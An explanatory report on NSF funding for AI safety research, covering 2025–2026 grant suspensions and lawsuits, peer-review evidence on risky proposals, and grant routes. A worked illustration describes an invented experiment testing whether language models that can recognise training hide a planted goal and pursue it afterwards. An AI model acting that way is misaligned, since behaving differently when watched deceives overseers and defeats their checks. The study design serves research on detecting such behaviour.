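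In September 2025, US District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the cuts to Harvard's research funding were illegal retaliation and ordered the government to restore more than $2.6 billion. The government had justified the cuts by citing Harvard's handling of antisemitism. Casey and Thanawala (2026) reported in *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that the judge found the research had little to do with discrimination against Jews.

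The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 5, 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), the government's lawyer argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles claims for money against the government. Harvard's lawyer replied that the university wanted protection from future retaliation, which only a district court could order. The three judges seemed skeptical of the government's argument, but they do not appear to have ruled yet.

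The safety award should therefore have been restored in the autumn of 2025. An appeal could still reverse that, but the outcome may no longer matter much for this project. If it was a three-year Foundation grant, it would have ended around the autumn of 2026 unless NSF extended it.

At the end of July 2025, NSF suspended 280 grants to UCLA with $90 million unspent, according to *NSF Grant Suspensions at UCLA total $90M lost in value* (Shan 2025). Of these grants, 65 were in computing. The safety award was probably one of them, although Shan's summary does not list individual awards. NSF did not target UCLA's partner, the University of Illinois, so researchers there could probably continue if they had their own linked award, but not if UCLA paid them through a subaward.

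A lawsuit by University of California (UC) researchers had already given UCLA's researchers some protection. On June 23, 2025, US District Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF to restore UC researchers' grants that it had ended by form letter. NSF reinstated 114 awards. On August 12, Lin ruled that the UCLA suspensions violated the June order and told NSF to restore those grants too.

The legal position has since become less clear. On May 26, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the part of Lin's June order that rested on the First Amendment, finding that the agencies had probably broken the law by ending grants over the researchers' perceived viewpoints. But it sent the claims about how the agencies made their decisions to the Court of Federal Claims. On November 16, the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC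 research grant cuts* (2026). The grants at stake across UC were worth roughly a billion dollars, according to Zinshteyn's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Trump’s effort to impose DEI policies* (2026).

This outcome protects a researcher whose grant NSF ended because of the views it seemed to promote. It may do less for the UCLA safety team, because NSF suspended that university's grants over a dispute with the university, not over its researchers' views. There is no sign that NSF has suspended the team's award again. The new disruptions that Ross listed for April and May 2026 were 18 suspensions at Berkeley and one termination of a grant on a diversity topic. NSF based the Berkeley suspensions on claims that researchers had not fully disclosed foreign funding, which the researchers said they had never received. NSF had already terminated two of those 18 grants in 2025, and a court had restored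 them.

### Which subjects were exposed

NSF told researchers in 2025 that "there is not a list of words" to avoid. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions* that federal agencies had admitted using keywords about diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19 to screen and terminate over a thousand UC grants. The admission covered several agencies, so it isn't clear how far it applies to NSF, and The Dispute Index still lists the use of keywords as disputed. If agencies did screen grants this way, an applicant's choice of words could matter as much as the purpose of the research.

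In the best-documented AI example, NSF ended Casey Fiesler's grant for research on AI literacy more than a year early. Fiesler had considered it "totally safe" and received no explanation, but suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the abstract, according to a New York Times story in The Spokesman-Review.

| Wording or aim | How it fits the April 2025 priorities | What happened to a known award |
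|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | NSF said it would not fund research to combat it | NSF ended the AI literacy grant |
| Preference for minority students | Conflicts with the rule that activities be open to everyone | A Nebraska–Augusta safety award with this wording is listed as running until July 2027 |
| Preventing bias and discrimination | Depends on whether the benefits are limited to particular groups | The UCLA–Illinois safety award had this aim and probably survived until the dispute with UCLA |
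| Verification and robustness | No conflict | NSF suspended such work at UCLA along with everything else |

In the abstract of the Nebraska–Augusta award, reposted by FindGrants, the researchers promised "priority consideration" for students from underrepresented minorities. NSF said it no longer wanted this, yet the award seems to still be active. NSF may have overlooked the passage, or may have decided that one sentence about outreach was not a reason to end a project on self-driving cars. The listing is weak evidence because it comes from a commercial website, but it suggests that such wording did not always lead to termination.

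The UCLA and Illinois project is a useful test because only some of its aims were at risk under NSF's new priorities. NSF's summary includes verification, safety constraints and preventing "bias and discrimination". According to Shan, NSF had ended only seven UCLA grants before July 2025, most of them for a center on diverse leadership in science, so the safety award was probably still running when the dispute began, three months after the new priorities took effect. Fairness may have been less risky as one aim of a technical project than as a project's main subject, although a single award isn't enough to show this.

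Outsiders' lists were also a poor guide to which grants NSF would terminate. In February 2025, Senator Ted Cruz released a database of NSF grants that he linked to diversity programs. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, found that 13 MIT grants in the database were still active on May 1, and that it didn't include a grant to Adam Berinsky and David Rand that NSF had terminated.

Once the government targeted a university, a grant could be suspended even if its subject was purely technical. The UCLA suspensions included six grants from the core AI program, Robust Intelligence, and six from the security program. The largest group was in mathematics and the physical sciences, which have little to do with the disputed subjects.

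### What universities and grantees now do

UC scientists told reporters that their labs were rewording applications to avoid taboo topics, according to Newsday. A safety researcher may lose little by doing this. A team that studies why chatbots invent facts can write about "factual accuracy", which describes the problem better than "misinformation" does. But a team that wants to find out whether a hiring model rejects more women can't remove the comparison between men and women without giving up the project. It would do better to explain why the question requires the comparison, which is the exception NSF allows. Outreach plans are easier to fix, because a summer program can recruit at many kinds of school and accept any student.

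Some UC labs also slowed hiring because they feared having to lay people off if promised money disappeared. At Harvard, the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos planned to use emergency savings from industry gifts and other non-federal sources, and Gajos's students offered to do extra teaching, The Harvard Crimson reported. Such savings can keep a team together for a few months while a court considers its case. For AI safety researchers, though, industry gifts may come from the companies whose models they study.

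University research offices want researchers to report problems early. MIT's office monitors stop-work orders, changes to award terms and delays in grant reviews. It asked researchers who lost an NSF award to notify their department's leadership and the contract administrator. NJIT urged its researchers to read all of NSF's guidance on the new priorities. A PI has only 30 days to claim costs, and so has good reason to keep the accounts current and ask the university to claim money from NSF every month.

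After the June 2025 order, NSF reinstated the UC awards with their original end dates and did not add the weeks or months the researchers had lost. Teams that needed more time had to request a no-cost extension, and teams whose PI had left in the meantime had to ask NSF to approve a replacement.

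## How speculative and catastrophic-risk proposals fare in review

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI expect merit review to filter out the research they care about most. They think reviewers will fund a proof about a drone but reject a study of whether a future model might deceive its developers. Others think academics can do useful work on long-term risks and that NSF can find and fund it.

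In the 2022 debate over whether to seek NSF money, Murphy (2022) wrote in *Action* that a few small steps had "the chance to dramatically increase funding for AI Safety". Besides the worry about relabeled work, one critic objected that everyone they knew in the field who had taken NSF or other government money seemed to regret it because it had distorted their research. The critic gave no names or numbers, and people who were happy with their grants may have had less reason to mention them.

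The same disagreement appears in other discussions on the Effective Altruism Forum. A commenter on *The Role of Academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university with an endowed chair in safety would fund "whatever their professors would have been doing anyway", but thought a funder could judge a specific project on its merits. *The Academic Contribution to AI Safety Seems Large* defends academia, but one reader replied that most academics who do safety research have advisors without good ideas about long-term alignment.

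The critics may be right that NSF funds little of this work, but the reason may be that researchers submit few proposals for it, not that reviewers reject them.

### Ideas that never reach a reviewer

Many researchers with speculative or catastrophic-risk ideas may never apply. In the 2022 debate, critics expected good safety researchers to prefer private funders because they had shorter forms and decided faster. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, note that scientists may keep risky ideas from a funder they suspect of punishing risk. They cite a survey of researchers supported by Fast Grants, a private program, in which 78% said they would have changed their research significantly if funding agencies' demands had not constrained them.

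A funding call that names alignment research as its subject can attract many applicants. The UK government's AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The applicants came from 42 countries, so the total doesn't show how many Americans would apply to NSF, but interest in alignment research clearly extends well beyond a few specialist groups.

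Eligibility and scope rules exclude more ideas. A researcher without an eligible employer can't apply alone, and a good project may not fit any open call. Work on jailbreaks, for example, fell outside the scope of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers with sound ideas about catastrophic risk, 50 never apply to NSF, 15 have no eligible employer, and 15 have projects that fit no call. Reviewers see the other 20 proposals, and NSF funds about four at its 2025 funding rate of 19%. If hostile reviewers halved that rate, they would eliminate two grants, while 80 ideas would already have been lost before review. An outsider who counted only the awards could not tell these causes apart.

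Time also filters out ideas. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that the length of the software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would roughly triple during the six months NSF aims to take over a decision, and grow about a thousandfold during a three-year grant:

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

2^(36/3.6) = 1,024

The trend may well slow, but even a slower trend would favor theory and general methods over tests of one current model. The delay also especially deters the most worried researchers, because someone who expects dangerous AI within two years has little reason to wait six months for a three-year grant.

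### How reviewers treat novelty

The best experiment on how reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 evaluators, who each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals out of 150 on a ten-point scale, giving 2,130 scores in total. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals.

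A proposal counted as novel if it combined keywords that had not appeared together in earlier medical papers. Moving from the bottom to the top of the novelty scale was associated with a score 2.67 points lower (standard error 0.64). The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this drop. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty was associated with higher scores, so the evaluators seem to have liked new ideas up to a point.

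This finding is weaker than it looks. Boudreau and colleagues could not randomize novelty, so they compared different proposals and adjusted for factors such as the author's publications and the number of figures. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. Without the adjustments, the drop in score was 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which could easily be chance. The researchers argue that the adjusted estimate is better, but they could not rule out that very novel proposals really are worse on average.

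Other studies differ on whether novelty hurts a proposal. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a Swiss funding program in which scientists who did novel research got lower ratings and fewer awards. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) reports no significant link between a proposal's novelty and its success at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder. The paper treats this result as support for the view that funders prefer conventional ideas, but such a preference should have produced a negative link.

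### Expert reviewers are stricter

Boudreau and colleagues have better evidence on expertise because they randomized who read which proposal. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose research was furthest from it, probably because experts notice more problems.

If NSF's reviewers don't understand AI risk, as some complain, they won't necessarily give proposals about it lower scores. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations* cites research in which committees marked down subjects outside their own expertise, but in the randomized experiment, reviewers from outside a proposal's field gave higher scores. An alignment researcher on a panel would see why a proposal about hidden goals matters, but might also be the first to see that its test can't tell a hidden goal from a random error. A PI who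 suggests such a reviewer can expect a better-informed review, but not necessarily a higher score.

### How reviewers treat risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt studied risk separately from novelty, because a new idea can be safer than an old one. They used data on 103,164 grant cycles from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They measured risk in four ways and compared how often the riskiest tenth and the safest tenth of grants won renewal.

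| Sign of risk | Drop in renewal rate, in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Results were either outstanding or very poor | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Results disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| The PI moved away from their own earlier research | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| The research stood apart from what others in the field were doing | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Novelty was associated with a higher renewal rate, but risk was penalized, more heavily for new investigators. This puts a field as young as AI safety at a disadvantage.

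All of these projects had already won funding once, so the penalty for risk could be larger at the first application. But Azoulay and Greenblatt judged risk partly by how the first grant turned out, which NIH's reviewers could also see. The reviewers may have been reacting to disappointing results rather than to risk itself.

An experiment reported in *Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) avoids this problem. It gave reviewers mock comments on a proposal and varied the risks and weaknesses the comments described. The risks predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did. There is also evidence that the European Research Council penalizes high-risk research. Overall, the evidence for a penalty on risk is fairly consistent, but the evidence on novelty is mixed.

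Even a modest penalty can do a lot of damage when few proposals succeed. Assume that panel scores follow a bell curve and that NSF funds everything above a cutoff. A proposal that loses half a standard deviation then has these odds:

| Overall funding rate | Chance of an average proposal after the penalty |
|---|---|
| 26% (2021) | 13% |
| 19% (2025) | 8% |
| 8% (the rate in the 2027 budget request) | 3% |

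No study shows that speculative safety proposals lose exactly this much in review. But if they lose anything, falling funding rates will hurt them more than most other proposals.

### Preliminary results and speculative motives

Some scientists blame the penalty on speculative proposals on the demand for preliminary results. Brookings (2023) describes a concern that NIH expects early findings as proof that a project is feasible. A PI who studies chatbots can run a pilot in a week, but for systems that do not exist yet, a PI can offer a small experiment on a current model, and reviewers may reasonably doubt that its results generalize well to future ones.

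Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers also dislike the motive. NSF's new Office of Metascience could do so quite easily by writing one proposal with two introductions, one about AI that escapes human control and one about AI that commits fraud, and randomly assigning reviewers to read one or the other. If scores varied as widely as in the medical school's competition, where the standard deviation was 2.6 points, the office would need about 420 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. It would need fewer if each reviewer also scored several ordinary proposals, because it could then adjust for how strict each reviewer is.

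### How much is luck

Reviewers also disagree a great deal about ordinary proposals. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, cite an early study of NSF in which differences between proposals explained only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual reviewers' scores. The rest came from the reviewers and the circumstances. If *r* is this share for one reviewer, the share for the average of *n* reviewers is

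*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The reliability of a proposal's average review score is between 29% and 54% with two reviewers, NSF's new minimum, and between 48% and 73% with 4.5, the recent average. Researchers commonly consider 75% good. A program at the low end of these ranges would need 15 reviewers per proposal to reach that level.

Picking different reviewers would probably not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced only about 3% of the disagreement to reviewers who were consistently strict or lenient. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

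Many funding decisions depend on who happens to review the proposal. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have gone unfunded with different reviewers. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* estimates that the outcome depends on the choice of reviewers for roughly 17% to 35% of all proposals.

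Better review scores predict better results overall, but perhaps not near the funding cutoff. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that the scores could distinguish the top 2% of grants but were almost no help in ranking those between 2% and 20%, the range where funders usually set the cutoff. Given a more productive and a less productive grant from the top fifth, choosing by score would identify the more productive one about 54% of the time.

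At a funding rate of 19%, most good proposals on any subject are rejected, so a single rejection is weak evidence of hostility to safety research. If the idea is sound, it usually makes sense to address the reviewers' criticisms and apply again, though Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected projects.

Speculative proposals might still fare worse than others if reviewers disagree about them more. Carson and colleagues (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that novel ideas seldom get high ratings from everyone, so a funder that averages scores tends to reject them. But Boudreau and colleagues found that scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, and Wang cites a study of 49 journals that found a similar result for papers.

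### From medicine to computing

Most of these studies are about medicine, where a failed project can waste years of laboratory work. Experiments in computing are often cheaper and quicker, so reviewers might tolerate more risk. There seems to be no comparable study of computing grants. The closest evidence comes from machine learning conferences, whose reviewers often sit on NSF's panels too.

The finding about luck carries over well to machine learning conferences. The NeurIPS 2021 organizers had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and rerunning the whole process would have changed about half of the accepted list (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

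*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used first-round ratings for 2027 to simulate decisions at ICLR, another leading conference. With new reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers would get in again, compared with 32% if the conference chose at random. The same comparison for 2023 gave 56%, so the process seems to have become less reliable as submissions grew eightfold. These figures show no comparable growth in submissions at NSF, but NSF has also reduced the number of reviews it requires. In the simulation's last year, having fewer reviews per paper accounted for a large part of ICLR's loss of reliability.

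The penalty on novelty is less clear in machine learning, where new subjects can evidently be an advantage. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists ten fast-growing topics at ICLR, such as AI agents and language models that judge other models. In 2026 the conference accepted an average of 32.5% of papers on these topics, compared with about 25% for ten older topics with little or no growth.

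However, Xu and colleagues chose the new topics because they had grown, so the list would leave out any topic that reviewers disliked and researchers then abandoned. Fashionable topics also differ from speculative ones. Papers on AI agents are about systems that people already use, and their experiments are finished before review, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to judge work that nobody has done.

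The same study gives safety researchers a reason to choose their NSF program carefully. Among papers with an average score near 5, the conference accepted 53% in the five most favored topics and 7% in the five least favored. The gap between a typical pair of topics in 2026 was much smaller, about 6 percentage points. If NSF's panels differ in a similar way, the same ratings could still lead to an award in one program and a rejection in another.

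### What NSF's record can and can't settle

NSF keeps declined proposals confidential, so outsiders don't know how many speculative safety projects it has rejected. Its awards show that it doesn't ban them outright. In 2023 it funded a Harvard project called "A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term" and a project at UCLA and Illinois whose goals included aligning AI with human values.

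According to NSF's summary, the Harvard project is meant to provide mathematical assurances that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior. The summary doesn't mention catastrophe. The applicants may have argued from catastrophic risk in the full proposal, or may have decided that doing so wouldn't help. Either way, the funded project combined a long-term concern with methods that a theorist could judge.

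The number of such awards can't show whether reviewers were biased unless the number of applications is also known. Suppose the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems drew 100 proposals, and only the Harvard project among the 11 winners counts as long-term. If five of the 100 proposals were about long-term risk, NSF funded 20% of those and 11% of the rest, which would suggest that reviewers favored long-term work. If 30 were, it funded 3% of those and 14% of the rest, which would suggest that reviewers avoided it.

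Researchers could find out which is closer to the truth. Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) reports on an analysis of thousands of NSF and NIH applications, including some confidential rejected ones. A similar study could compare the ratings of proposals on long-term risk with those of other safety proposals. Researchers would also need to read the reviews, because the proposals might have received low ratings for being weak.

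There seem to be no public first-hand accounts from applicants, reviewers or program officers of NSF rejecting a project because it dealt with catastrophic risk. Reviewers and staff have to keep proposals confidential, and applicants may not want to publicize a rejection.

European researchers have spoken more openly about competitive funding in general. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, a senior Dutch researcher says the system works only for established ideas and methods, and others describe designing projects to win funding rather than to be original. Many blame the emphasis on track record, which makes it risky to leave one's discipline. That would affect the control theorists whom Open Philanthropy may have hoped to draw into work on language models. But these complaints come from people who compete for grants, and most comments on the subject were negative,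 so they are better evidence of how researchers choose projects than of how reviewers judge them.

### An illustration: a proposal about hidden goals

The following proposal, panel and numbers are invented. A principal investigator wants to know whether advanced models will hide their goals during training and pursue them after release. The first draft explains how such a model could cause a catastrophe, then proposes to search several large models for signs of concealment.

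A fair panel could object to this draft without dismissing the danger. It might ask how the PI would recognize a goal, what a failed search would mean, and why anyone should expect a result within three years.

For the second draft, the PI turns the question into an experiment. The team trains each of 40 copies of an open-weight shopping assistant to steer customers toward a particular brand, then trains them all to stop. For 20 copies, a label marks every conversation in the second round of training, so a model could learn to stop steering customers only when it sees the label. For the other 20, the label appears at random, so it carries no information.

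Afterwards, the team measures how often each copy still promotes the brand:

hidden-goal gap = rate without the label − rate with the label.

If the first group promotes the brand in 30% of unlabeled conversations and 2% of labeled ones, its gap is 28 points. If the second group's rates are 4% and 2%, its gap is 2 points. The difference of 26 points is the effect of being able to recognize training.

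The PI can also show that the study is large enough. If the gap typically varies by 15 points from one copy to another, 20 copies per group give the team about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × 15 × √(2/20) ≈ 13 points.

This draft answers most of the panel's questions, but each answer gives up something the PI wanted to know.

| Panel's objection | Change in the second draft | What the change loses |
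|---|---|---|
| "Goal" has no clear definition | The team plants a simple goal and counts a behavior | Goals that develop by accident, which may look different |
| Nobody could tell whether a model is hiding anything | A label reveals which conversations are training | Models that work this out for themselves |
| A search that finds nothing proves nothing | The team compares two groups of copies | The chance of finding something nobody thought to test |
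| The danger depends on forecasts about future AI | The PI writes about unreliable commercial assistants | The reason for the project, and perhaps the interest of students who care about it |

The second loss in the table is the most serious. A model that promotes a brand only when it sees no label may have learned a simple rule, without any plan to deceive. A positive result would be useful because it would show that training can leave unwanted behavior in place where the developers don't look, but it would not show that the model was hiding anything on purpose. A negative result would provide little evidence about more capable models.

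The PI can keep part of the original idea. A fifth of the computing time could go to models with no planted goal, which would be trained on conflicting rewards and checked for behavior that changes between training and use. If this search finds nothing, the main experiment still produces a publishable result. The PI can also mention the long-term danger in a short paragraph after the nearer-term benefit, so that reviewers who don't share the concern still have a reason to support the project.

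Recasting a proposal like this isn't dishonest, provided the PI intends to run the experiment and describes it accurately. The first draft had real scientific weaknesses, and some of the panel's objections improved it. The danger is that if every team studies planted goals because panels understand them, the field may learn a lot about planted goals but very little about how real ones arise.

### Routes for unusual ideas

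NSF has two kinds of grant for ideas that ordinary panels may handle badly. Both have long names, so everyone uses the acronyms.

An EAGER grant (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) pays for early work on an untested but potentially transformative idea. NSF's 2024 guide caps these grants at $300,000 and two years. Program officers can approve them without outside reviewers, which makes the program officer's opinion decisive. A principal investigator must first send a short concept outline and can submit the proposal only after a program officer agrees in writing.

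Under the earlier example budget, $300,000 would pay for one month of the PI's time each summer, travel, small purchases and one PhD student for two years. This would cover the open-ended part of the hidden-goals project, whose results could serve as preliminary findings for a larger proposal. The larger proposal would then go through ordinary review, so an EAGER grant postpones the panel's objections and gives the PI time to answer them. NSF does not want applicants to use EAGER for projects that would suit a regular program, so the PI has to explain why the idea is too early for one rather than argue that reviewers would dislike it.

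A RAISE grant (Research Advanced by Interdisciplinary Science and Engineering) can be much larger, up to $1 million over as many as five years. It funds work that falls between disciplines, and NSF staff can also approve it on their own judgment. At least two program officers from distinct fields must support it. A team could pair a computer scientist who studies hidden goals in AI systems with an economist who studies how people behave when they know an inspector is coming. The project would need a real contribution from economics, because a program officer in that field would have to justify funding it.

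Both routes depend on finding a program officer who likes the idea, and NSF now has fewer program officers. In August 2026, NSF encouraged more use of short-term grants, which should help. The 2024 limits may change when the agency finishes its new guide, so a PI should confirm them before planning a budget.

Through the X-Labs initiative, which began in May 2026, NSF plans to invest $1.5 billion over the next decade in independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs, who receive money as they reach agreed milestones. FAS's *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* welcomes the program because team-based work toward a specific goal has never fit well into ordinary project grants. It also acknowledges a critical essay in *Science*.

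In September, NSF opened a competition on AI for physical systems and announced two more topics, "From Sequence to Function" and "Computation at the Limit of Physics", which completed its list for 2026. None of the three is about AI safety, although a team that builds robots would need to deal with it. A safety lab would probably have to wait for NSF to choose a suitable topic, whereas a PI can propose an EAGER on any subject a program officer will accept. Milestones would also suit some safety projects better than others. A team could promise a tool that detects planted goals in 90% of test models by a certain date, but it could hardly promise to discover by then whether accidental goals exist.

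NSF wants to try golden tickets, which would let one enthusiastic reviewer save a proposal that the others reject. Such proposals are fairly common. Wang cites figures from a Swiss funder, where 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. But when Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected, papers with one unusually keen reviewer did about as well in later citations as papers drawn by lottery. Taking the rejected papers with the best average scores did better, by 7.75 percentile points.

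A real golden ticket might work better than Wang's result suggests, because a reviewer who has only one would save it for a favorite, while Wang had to infer enthusiasm from scores. Citations are also a poor measure for safety research, since a correct paper about a danger few people take seriously may get little attention. Still, NSF could build a useful comparison into its trials based on this result. For every proposal it funds with a golden ticket, it could also fund the best-rated proposal that just missed the cutoff, then see which group produces more.
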